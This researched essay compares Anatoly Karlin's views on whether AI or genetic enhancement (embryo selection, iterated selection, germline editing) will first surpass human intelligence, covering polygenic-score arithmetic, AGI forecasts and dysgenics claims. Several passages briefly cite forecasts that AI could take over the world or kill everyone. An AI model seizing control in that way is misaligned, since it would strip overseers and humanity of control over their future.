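# Anatoly Karlin on whether AI or genetic enhancement will first exceed human intelligence

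## What Karlin has written about the two routes

Anatoly Karlin blogs about the long-run future of human and machine intelligence. Karlin has published in The Unz Review (an American opinion webzine), on a personal site, on Substack, and on the forum LessWrong as "akarlin". Karlin compares two ways that minds more capable than any living person's might arise. Engineers might build them as software, or parents and doctors might produce them by changing which genes children inherit.

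The AI route has two thresholds: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and machine superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. The genetic route has no such agreed thresholds, and it covers several techniques that differ greatly in power and in how close they are to use.

### How the genetic route would work

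The simplest technique is embryo selection. A couple undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually has several embryos. A laboratory takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA, and uses it to predict a trait. The couple then has the embryo with the best prediction implanted.

The prediction is a polygenic score. Traits such as height and intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. Researchers estimate each effect by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their measured traits, and the score adds the effects up:

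score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is the estimated effect of one copy. The score is a statistical guess, and two embryos with the same score can grow into quite different adults. Selection is also limited because every embryo gets its DNA from the same two parents, so choosing among ten embryos means choosing among ten combinations of those parents' DNA.

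Iterated embryo selection would get around that limit by repeating the process in the laboratory. Technicians would score a batch of embryos, keep the best, turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into a new batch, and start again. Only the last batch would supply a child. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the technique in this form, in 2009. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2014 paper. The technique is attractive because several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. The main technical obstacle, according to EA Forum, is deriving the eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

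Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the child and its descendants inherit the change. It could introduce variants that neither parent carries, which ordinary selection cannot do. *How to Make Superbabies*, a post from February 2025, proposes heritable edits on a large scale, with aims ranging from lower diabetes risk to higher intelligence. Its writer has a stake in the method as one of two cofounders working on it, but the post still presents it as a roadmap with barriers left to overcome.

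### What "biosingularity" means

None of these techniques is a biosingularity by itself. The word is modelled on "singularity", the idea that machines able to improve their own design would set off a runaway increase in intelligence. In a biosingularity, changes to human biology would produce more intelligent people, who would improve the methods and produce even more intelligent people, and so on.

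People disagree about how fast the loop has to run to count as a biosingularity. The philosopher David Pearce, who was using the word by 2012, thought that germline engineering would eventually lead to superintelligence, but over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He called that a momentous discontinuity but denied that it was a biosingularity. Long human generations slow the loop. A better AI system can start work on its successor as soon as training ends, whereas a child with an excellent genome needs about two decades of growing up and schooling before contributing to genetics. Iterated embryo selection speeds up the breeding, but the resulting children still take as long to grow up.

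More recent usage is looser. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) uses "biosingularity" for a plan to create a successor species of highly enhanced humans, typically by iterated embryo selection. These people would then work on the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In this sense, a single very large jump in human ability would count as a biosingularity, even if the enhanced generation never produced a more capable one. The plan requires the enhanced people to exist before dangerous AI does.

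### Karlin's position in 2023

In 2023 Karlin joined a LessWrong discussion of a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions. The article called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large AI training runs. (LessWrong's *AI Development Pause* page lists Yudkowsky's own posting of the article under 8 April 2023.) Karlin opposed the stop, partly for reasons related to human genetics.

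Karlin believes that there is a dysgenic trend, meaning that the average genetic predisposition to high intelligence is falling because of differences in family size. If this trend exists and is large enough, a society that halts AI cannot count on human researchers to keep up the pace of invention. In the comments, Karlin names two broad ways to make up for the decline. AI could do more of the inventing or, failing that, societies could raise human intelligence. For the second, Karlin mentioned the genomics of IQ first and then neural augmentation. The same list includes "animal uplift", which means raising the intelligence of other species.

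Three futures follow from this, though Karlin did not set them out as a list:

- AI development continues. Karlin put the risk of ruin at something like 1%, against the 50% or more that Karlin attributed to Yudkowsky and others.
- Governments restrict AI, but much more money goes into the genetics of intelligence and other ways of raising it. Karlin was willing to support restrictions on these terms, "against my better judgment", provided that research on life extension also got far more money.
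- Governments restrict AI and genetic enhancement becomes taboo. Karlin expected centuries of technological stagnation.

Karlin put a number only on the first of these, the chance that AI ends in disaster. That number does not estimate how likely AGI is or how soon it will arrive. Karlin described the likelihood of the taboo on enhancement only as "some chance", and blamed bioethicists and "various ideologues" for it. The doubt about the genetic route was therefore political, and Karlin did not argue that the science would fail.

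Another commenter gave the only date for genetic enhancement in that part of the exchange, guessing that embryo selection for intelligence would be available in certain countries within 30 years and that its effect would swamp any natural decline. Karlin neither disputed nor adopted this timing. He replied that prospects without AI looked somewhat worse than the commenter supposed, because the taboo might hold.

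Karlin did not say directly in these comments whether AGI or enhanced people would come first, but the comments seem to lean towards AI. Karlin described AI as already under way and said it would take a restrictive regime to hold it back, while genetic enhancement was still short of money and at risk of prohibition. Karlin's strong worry about losing AI would also be odd if a generation of enhanced researchers were about to arrive anyway.

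That inference deserves little weight because it rests on an argument about policy, and someone can oppose a ban on a technology while thinking the technology is decades off. The remarks also come from a single year, so we can't tell from them whether Karlin changed his mind. He made them in the first months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when many people were revising their expectations about AI, and he did not say in them whether the new language models had altered an earlier forecast.

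*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* describes a plan to enhance human intelligence because more intelligent people might make AI safe. Karlin instead wanted the genomics money as insurance against a long decline in human ability, in case AI was not available to compensate for it. He does not suggest in the comments that AI should wait until enhanced people are ready to build it.

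Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* predicts that direct editing of embryos for cognitive ability will likely have begun by 2050, and that the people designing the machines of that time will themselves be smarter. In this view, the two routes advance together and reinforce each other. In his 2023 comments, Karlin treats them more like substitutes, each valuable largely because the other might be blocked. On that reasoning, which route arrives first matters less than whether at least one does.

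## How far genetic selection could raise intelligence

A biosingularity needs much larger gains from genetics than any clinic offers. The best geneticists are already far above average in intelligence, so producing a generation that can improve on their methods probably means raising children's intelligence by several standard deviations (each is 15 IQ points). Choosing among one couple's embryos yields less than one standard deviation. To get several, technicians would have to repeat the selection many times, and the effects of genetic variants would have to keep adding up well outside the range in which anyone has measured them.

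### One round of selection

A short formula gives the average benefit of implanting the embryo with the highest score instead of a random one from the same couple:

expected gain = M × √(R² ÷ 2) × 15 IQ points

M is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, or how far above average the best of n embryos typically lies. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo adds less. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the polygenic score predicts. The formula halves it because only about half of the additive genetic variance, which comes from summing the effects of variants, occurs among siblings. The rest is between families, so selecting among one couple's embryos cannot use it.

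Selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that predicts 33% of the variance in intelligence, would gain about 9 IQ points (1.54 × √(0.33 ÷ 2) × 15). This matches the estimate in Gwern Branwen's cost-benefit analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Branwen got the 33% by pooling studies of how much common genetic variants could explain if researchers knew the effect of every one, so 9 points is a ceiling for scores based on those variants. More reliable IQ tests would raise it to about 11. Even a score that captured all the heritable variance in adult intelligence, which Branwen puts at 80% of the total, would yield 14.6 points from ten embryos.

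Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper, which Branwen set out to extend, has somewhat higher figures. They simulated 10 million couples and found average gains of 4.2 points for the better of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten, 18.8 for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000. They used the same method but assumed that common variants account for half of the variance. That assumption came from a 2011 study of about 3,500 people, and most later estimates are lower. Even with these gains, they expected the effect to be "socially negligible over one generation" if only people who already needed IVF used selection.

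Gains in real clinics fall well short of these ceilings. IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the genetic scores available in 2016 and realistic losses at each stage, Branwen estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points in two groups of patients. Testing cost about $1,500 plus $200 per embryo. Branwen valued an IQ point at between $3,270 and $16,151 in earnings. After the cost of testing, parents lost about $360 on average at the low value and gained about $6,200 at the high value.

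### Why scores work less well between siblings

Most published accuracy figures for genetic scores come from comparing unrelated people. Embryo selection compares siblings, and for intelligence, accuracy differs greatly between the two comparisons. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, measured both kinds of accuracy in a long-running study of British twins. They tested how well a score predicted general cognitive ability among unrelated people. They also tested non-identical twins, who are genetically like ordinary siblings but the same age, to see how well the difference in their scores predicted the difference in their test results.

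In early adulthood the standardised effect was 0.30 among unrelated people but 0.15 between twins. Squaring these gives the R² for the formula, which is 9% for unrelated people and about 2% for twins. Using the twin figure lowers the expected gain from ten embryos from 4.9 points to about 2.5. The twin estimate is imprecise, and within its margin of error the expected gain could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 4 points.

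Several things that siblings share can inflate a score's accuracy in the wider population:

- People tend to have children with partners of similar ability and education, so helpful variants pile up in the same families.
- Some variants are more common in social or ancestral groups that do better for other reasons.
- Parents pass on a home as well as genes, and the two often go together.

For height, the effect between adult twins was 87% of the effect among unrelated people, so the twin method does not by itself eliminate prediction. The effect seems to shrink especially for cognitive and educational traits. Much of the gap closed when Lin and colleagues adjusted for the families' socioeconomic status.

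Accuracy also falls when a couple's ancestry differs from that of the people in the original genetic studies. Many variants in a score predict intelligence only because they sit near a variant that affects it, and people usually inherit the two together. Those pairings differ between populations, so a good marker in Europeans may be a poor one in people of African ancestry.

On the other hand, 2.5 points is probably a bit too low. Short tests are noisy, which makes real relationships look weaker than they are. Branwen cites a 13-question test with a reliability of 0.65. If the twins' tests were that noisy, correcting for it would raise the gain to about 3 points. Lin and colleagues also used a score derived from a 2018 study, and companies say they now have better ones.

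### What companies sell in 2026

Orchid reports only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, according to WAER (2026), an American public radio station. Herasight's standard product costs $50,000, and *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* notes that a cheaper health-only version leaves out IQ. Nucleus Genomics charges about $6,000 on top of IVF to score up to 20 embryos, according to Komando's *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (2026).

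Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the gap of about 14 points Nucleus advertises is the average difference between the best and worst of ten embryos, which the company's model, presented in September 2026, puts at 14.3 points. Parents who would otherwise have had an average embryo gain half of that, about 7.2 points. Nucleus says the model explains about 19% of the variance, based on tests on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. With 19% in the formula, the gain is 7.1 points, so the company's arithmetic is correct, but whether the model is that accurate is an open question. Komando mentions an outside analysis that puts the benefit nearer 5 points, which implies an accuracy of about 9% if that analysis also assumed ten embryos.

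The formula gives these average gains, in IQ points, before any losses during IVF:

| Source of the accuracy figure | Variance predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, between twins | 2% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, unrelated people | 9% | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Nucleus, as reported by Radar Digital | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Branwen, all common variants | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |
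| Branwen, everything heritable | 80% | 11.0 | 14.6 |

An older estimate falls near the top of the table. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues calculated in *Cell* that parents could expect to gain about 2.5 IQ points by screening five embryos. Mother Jones (2026) reported that figure along with the view of Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, who calls the gain "very minimal" and considers it pretty much impossible at present to get smart children this way.

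Professional bodies oppose selling the tests. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening lacks the evidence of benefit and safety needed for a clinical service. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) notes that scientists disagree about the practice.

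Selection needs only a sum of small genetic effects that ranks siblings better than chance, and the twin data suggest that such sums exist. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that intelligence has no definitive set of genetic markers, only hundreds of places in the genome with very slight associations. That is true, but it doesn't rule out selection.

The advertising ruling, by contrast, concerns the individual child. Siblings differ by about 12 IQ points on average, and a polygenic score explains only a little of that difference. Even at Nucleus's claimed accuracy, the adult IQs of selected children would vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. A couple could pay for a predicted 7-point advantage and get a child who scores below the sibling they might have had. All of these gains are projections, because nobody has followed children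 selected this way to adulthood. The first baby whose parents used polygenic scores to choose among embryos was born only in 2020.

### Repeating the selection

Even with perfect genetic scores, selecting once among ten embryos could not raise IQ by much more than 15 points. Iterated embryo selection would exceed this limit by repeating the selection over several rounds. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post, quotes Shulman and Bostrom's assumption that eggs and sperm grown from the chosen embryos' stem cells would mature in six months or less.

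That conversion is the one step still missing in humans, since IVF clinics already do the DNA testing and fertilisation. In mice, researchers have turned skin cells into eggs that produced healthy pups. A single success with human cells wouldn't be enough, because the method needs the full conversion to work reliably many times in a row without damage building up in the cells.

If it did work, the gains could be large, in theory several standard deviations according to EA Forum. Suppose technicians pick the best of ten embryos in each family for twelve rounds. The total gain would be about 30 points at the accuracy that Lin and colleagues found between twins, and about 85 at the accuracy Nucleus claims. Both totals are too high, since each round uses up some of the variation available to the next. Still, they show that a weakness in the predictor that seems modest in a clinic could determine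 whether many rounds of selection produce a generation of very able people or one more able than any before it.

Repeatedly crossing the descendants of a few embryos would also bring harmful recessive variants together. To avoid this, Shulman and Bostrom say, technicians would need either to use many donors or to devote much of each round's selection to removing those variants. The resulting children would be less closely related to their parents than usual and more closely related to one another, which could put many parents off.

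Germline editing might avoid all this breeding, but it has to change the variants that actually affect intelligence. Selection can use a marker that merely sits near such a variant, whereas editing that marker does nothing. Branwen estimates that the chance of a given marker being the causal variant may be as low as 10%. At that rate, five safe edits worth 0.2 points each would yield an expected gain of 0.1 points, compared with one point if the causal variants were known perfectly. Editing for intelligence would need hundreds or thousands of accurate changes in one embryo. Branwen does not rule this out, because a 2019 experiment raised the record for edits in a single cell from about 60 to about 2,600, though those edits were to repeated sequences and not to thousands of different sites. By comparison, Mother Jones reports that the 2025 treatment of a baby with a rare liver disorder changed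 two base pairs in a gene that researchers had studied since the 1970s.

### Claims of IQs above 1,000

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* that a person with the best version of every relevant genetic variant would be about 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence, or an IQ of more than 1,000.

A simple model produces such a number. Suppose that N variants affect intelligence equally, and that each has a helpful and an unhelpful version, equally common. Almost everyone then has a near-even mix, and the effects mostly cancel out. A person with only helpful versions would be √(2N) genetic standard deviations above average. With 10,000 variants, that is about 141 genetic standard deviations, or about 100 ordinary ones if genes account for half of the variance in IQ. The calculation is correct if each variant adds the same amount however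 many others a person already has.

The evidence for that assumption covers a narrow range. Lin and colleagues looked for a bend in the relationship between genetic scores and ability and found none. But they had cognitive data on only about 2,200 unrelated people, and the highest scorer in a group of that size has a predicted IQ only about 15 points above average. Hsu's figure extends the line roughly a hundred times further. Hsu concedes that IQ scores may have no meaning there. This matters because an IQ expresses a rank among other people. If ability follows a bell curve, the top scorer among the about 100 billion people who have ever lived would have an IQ of around 200.

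Hsu's best reply is that breeding has shifted traits in some domestic plants and animals by as much as 30 standard deviations. Broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. Additive gains can clearly go far beyond a population's original range, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole idea just because nobody has seen people that intelligent.

A more cautious claim needs much less extrapolation. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises it as the possibility of a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. That would take a gain of about 100 points, which means at least 14 rounds at 7 points each, or 40 at 2.5 points each, even if variation did not run out. A gain that large would be enough for the biosingularity that Karlin compares with AI, and a gain of 30 points might be enough to speed up research considerably.

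The chicken comparison has a weakness even for these smaller gains. Breeders weigh each generation of birds and can drop a line that turns out sickly, but iterated embryo selection would run through a dozen generations without producing a person whose intelligence or health anyone could test. Branwen thinks harmful side effects are unlikely because variants linked to intelligence tend to go with better health, but that pattern, too, comes from people in the ordinary range. Technicians could stop after a few rounds to see how the children turn out, but they would have to wait for those children to grow up.

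## Which route is likely to arrive first

AI will very probably arrive first unless something stops it, because genetically enhanced children need time to grow up. A child conceived in December 2026 will be born in 2027, turn 20 in 2047 and turn 25 in 2052. Some prominent forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers around the time that child is born.

### How long the genetic route would take

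People born from today's embryos could hardly contribute to research before 2047 to 2052, and today's methods would add only a few points to their IQ. A biosingularity would need much stronger methods, and each year it takes to develop them delays those dates by a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that laboratories can reliably turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm by 2037. Twelve rounds of selection at six months each would last until 2043. The children would be born in 2044 and reach 20 to 25 between 2064 and 2069. If they improved the method at once, the next generation would reach the same age between about 2085 and 2095. Ten such generations would take more than two centuries, in line with the slow timescale David Pearce describes in *Biointelligence Explosion*.

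Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But in a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI is coming too soon for enhancement to help, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on speeding up genetic enhancement, expects adult methods to take decades as well, unless they get funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can study billions of living people to learn which variants go with intelligence, whereas a researcher testing a brain implant on one volunteer might wait a year for a single data point. Adult brains have also lost much of their flexibility, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to get drugs, cells or electrodes into them at scale. Benson-Tilsen has committed himself to the genetic method but says he could easily be wrong, and that he would switch if he thought strong adult enhancement could come sooner than a couple of decades.

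### How soon forecasters expect AI

In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several results from a ten-day period, but notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the proof with the company's Claude model, recalls guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). AI can therefore already do some of the hardest work in a field, but this does not show that it can replace the people in it.

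The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when that replacement will happen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their second milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to machine superintelligence.

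Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a scale with a lower starting point. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg would accept that a system had reached the goal only if it passed tests of all the typical tasks, and if teams of people with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point. In November 2026 he raised his 50% estimate for minimal AGI to a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

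Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a stricter definition than Legg's minimal AGI and expects AGI slightly later. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his definition requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

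| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis | AGI | Within two to three years, as of 2026 |

AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work falls between Legg's minimal AGI and full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between about 2030 and 2033, well before a child conceived today started secondary school.

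The 2027 forecast depends heavily on one estimate. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, judged that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. Either AI research is accelerating much sooner than they expected or METR's figure is too high, and METR would not be surprised by a true overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Depending on how they extrapolate from the evidence, Lifland and colleagues get dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

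The same group has moved its dates before. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a weaker milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. These forecasts are imprecise, since the median moved by more than a year in three months.

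Other people have also shortened their timelines since METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical. The forecasters who shortened their timelines are reacting to much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

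But the comparison with genetics doesn't need a precise AI forecast. If the Superhuman AI Researcher took ten times as long as Lifland and colleagues expect, it would arrive in the late 2030s, when a child conceived today would be about ten years old. The forecasts would have to be wrong by a factor of about twenty for enhanced people to come first, or by more if strong enhancement still needs years of laboratory work.

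### What happens to a forecast that enhanced people come first

Karlin gave no date for either route in his 2023 comments, so the new AI forecasts do not refute them. The forecasts do count against any unqualified prediction that enhanced people will surpass ordinary human intelligence before machines do. Neither has happened yet, so such a prediction could still come true, but that now looks very unlikely.

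Rapid progress in AI makes it less likely that AGI will prove very hard to build, but it doesn't refute a prediction that enhanced people will come first if AGI does prove that hard. A critic could fairly say that someone who made this prediction gave too much weight to AGI being hard, if they did.

That weight was easier to defend when experts expected AI later. The Nautilus essay that predicted embryo editing by 2050 cites a poll in which machine intelligence experts expected human-level AI around 2050 and superhuman AI less than 30 years after that. It argues that even those dates were probably too confident, comparing AI researchers to islanders who live among wartime debris and imagine they could soon make aluminium propellers themselves. On that timetable, children enhanced in the 2020s or 2030s could have grown up before superhuman AI existed.

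In 2023, Karlin worried about what would happen if governments restricted AI, regardless of how easy AGI might be to build. Current forecasts mostly assume that development continues, so they can't settle that question.

### The case for enhancement if AGI comes late

GeneSmith, the pseudonymous writer of *How to Make Superbabies*, thinks there is a more than 90% chance that AGI will arrive before enhanced children grow up if AI continues on its current path. He gives this estimate even though he is trying to develop the enhancement technology himself and so has a motive to believe there is time for it.

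GeneSmith thinks gene editing work becomes very important if a big AI disaster halts progress or a war destroys most of the world's chip factories. He thinks people underrate the chance of this. Gene editing would survive such a war better than AI, because ordinary laboratories can do nearly all the research and their supplies come from many places. AI depends on a few chip factories and on data centres that an enemy could bomb.

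Benson-Tilsen concedes even more, saying that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can learn and form new ideas for itself, can improve itself recursively, and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. This is a much higher bar than Legg's minimal AGI, so he could accept Legg's 65% and still expect what he calls AGI to be decades away.

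He rejects confident predictions of short timelines, such as a more than 80% chance of AGI within 15 years. He thinks AI has improved quickly mainly by absorbing skills from vast amounts of human writing, helped by training on tasks and by computers' speed. People still learn from far fewer examples and are better at forming good new concepts. He therefore sees no strong reason to believe that researchers already have most of the ideas AGI needs. AI's help with research doesn't change his mind much, because he doesn't think a shortage of coding is holding up the most important research.

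*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an earlier debate between Benson-Tilsen and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, contains a good reply. Demski put the chance of fast, unbounded, self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. He agreed that a model trained only to imitate human text would struggle to exceed what people write. But he argued that AI companies had since added training on human judgements of answers, and then on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that each step raised the limit on what models could do. He also argued that AI doesn't need to match people at everything if it becomes good enough at AI research to speed up work on its remaining weaknesses, and that researchers who fail at that work can try again.

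Events since then favour Demski. Both debaters agreed that the models of the time did badly on new problems, and Demski found that the models' proofs of new theorems typically contained a hidden, basic logical error. The Riemann proof, however, passed a computer check of every step. Benson-Tilsen could answer that mathematics is unusually easy to check and that a person guided the approach. METR's estimate is harder for him to dismiss because it concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole, not just coding. But faster progress with the current approach doesn't prove that it will lead to the kind of AGI he has in mind.

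A commenter on the *FAQ* suggests a possibility between the two positions. Language models of about 2031 might be able to build their own successors without human help, but only slowly, by training one model after another. It could take years for anyone to find a way to speed up self-improvement, and people might find it before the AI did. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "weird middle ground". By most definitions AGI would still have arrived first, but enhanced people might grow up in time to affect what came next.

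### How much the late case is worth

Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement deserves more effort even if AGI will probably come soon. Very few people work on it, so he thinks a newcomer would achieve more there than as, say, the 3,000th person in AI safety. He also suggests that a credible plan for abundance through human intelligence could weaken the motive for building AGI, though he expects that effect to be small.

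His main calculation supposes that enhanced people would "save the world" 40 years from now instead of 50. The extra decade matters only if AGI would have arrived during it. If h is the chance each year that AGI arrives, the benefit is:

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

At 5% a year, this comes to about 5 percentage points of existential risk, and at 10% a year, about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen calls the 10% rate "extremely aggressive", but some current forecasts are much higher. Even the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI implies about 30% a year, at which the benefit falls below one in a million.

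A constant yearly rate is too harsh on enhancement, though. If AGI had still not arrived by 2045, the likeliest explanations would be a ban, a catastrophe or a deep technical obstacle, and any of these would make its arrival in the following year less likely. A simpler calculation avoids the problem:

expected benefit = chance that AGI comes late × benefit if it does

GeneSmith's estimate implies a chance of late AGI of a little under 10%, rounded here to 10%. If AGI is late, faster work on enhancement might cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points, a figure chosen only for illustration. The expected reduction in risk is then 1 point. It would be 0.2 points if the chance of late AGI were 2%, and 3 points if it were 30%. A small chance of late AGI can therefore justify some investment if the benefit in that case is large.

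Benson-Tilsen's figures give the largest possible benefit because they assume that AGI is always catastrophic if it arrives before enhanced people can intervene, and that their intervention is certain to work. If enhanced people had only a one-in-five chance of succeeding, his 5 points would shrink to 1. If AGI carried the roughly 1% risk of ruin that Karlin gave in 2023, the 5 points would shrink to 0.05, even if the intervention were certain to work. Someone who shares Karlin's view of the danger therefore has little reason to hurry enhancement for AI safety, and Karlin's own reason for funding it was to keep invention going.

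The money and talent could also go elsewhere. If the chance of late AGI is 10%, enhancement has to do nine times as much good in that case as a rival project would do if AGI came early, just to match it. The shortage of people working on enhancement might make up that difference. But Benson-Tilsen deliberately leaves out ways enhancement could increase the risk from AGI. If some enhanced people went into AI research and helped build dangerous systems sooner, enhancement could do more harm than good in the late case, and a higher chance of late AGI would then make the investment look worse.

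## What each route, or neither, would mean for long-run progress

If governments stopped AI development and genetic enhancement failed too, Karlin would expect invention to stall for centuries. He argued this in his 2023 comments on Yudkowsky's proposed shutdown, where he also made a more immediate argument about people already alive.

### The cost of stopping AI

Karlin thinks AI will speed up research on ageing, so restricting it could delay life extension by years or decades. He put the resulting avoidable deaths at hundreds of millions to billions. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, so by his figures a shutdown would cause more deaths than it prevents.

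If an AI shutdown would lead to 100 million deaths by delaying life extension, it breaks even at a 1.25% risk of catastrophe. For a billion deaths, the break-even risk is 12.5%. Both figures assume that a shutdown would remove the risk entirely, that AI would deliver life extension, and that future generations don't count. Another commenter objected to excluding future generations, since extinction would prevent all later births, and thought even a 1% risk could justify several decades of safety research. Karlin agreed that it was "a question of probabilities" and said that everyone would turn against the machines if the risk were 50% or more.

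Karlin also feared that control of AI could turn into a cult. He compared this with public opinion on civilian nuclear technology since the 1950s, which he blames for the loss of nuclear-powered spacecraft. The comparison matters because his argument about stagnation needs restrictions that last for centuries, and the indefinite stop that Yudkowsky wanted could last that long if public opinion hardened behind it. The argument runs roughly like this, though Karlin did not set it out in steps:

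- Progress depends on very able people.
- Their numbers are falling, because people with a lower genetic predisposition to high intelligence have more children.
- Restrictions keep AI from making up for the loss, and a taboo keeps genetic enhancement from doing so.
- Innovation therefore stalls.
- Meanwhile, people inclined to have large families make up more of each generation, and the population grows to the limit of what industry can support.

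Karlin calls this future the Age of Malthusian Industrialism, although he describes it without using that name in the 2023 comments. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Karlin expects this limit to return in "quite a grisly way", through pandemics and shortages, until "Clarkian selection" favours thrift and intelligence again. The phrase refers to the economic historian Gregory Clark, who argues that richer families in pre-industrial England left more surviving children and so spread the traits that had made them rich. On this account, the stagnation would eventually end, but humanity would face other existential risks in the meantime.

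### Is inherited ability falling?

The best-known evidence comes from Iceland, where Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied how many children 109,120 people had, and when. People with higher polygenic scores for education, especially women, had fewer children and had them later. This held after adjusting for how much education people actually got, so time spent studying can't be the whole explanation. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast.

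*Slightly Against Underpopulation*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the loss at about 0.3 IQ points per decade, which would bring the American average to 97.5 in 2100 by today's standards. The figure is plausible but probably a little high. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, a genetic standard deviation is about 10.6 points, so a decline of 0.02 to 0.03 genetic standard deviations per decade equals 0.2 to 0.3 points. That calculation assumes that exactly the same variants affect education and intelligence, so it probably overstates the loss.

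Education scores also reflect family advantages. In *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits*, adjusting for parents' scores reduced the link between children's scores and their school results at 16 by 34%. A falling score therefore overstates the fall in the genes that directly help a child learn.

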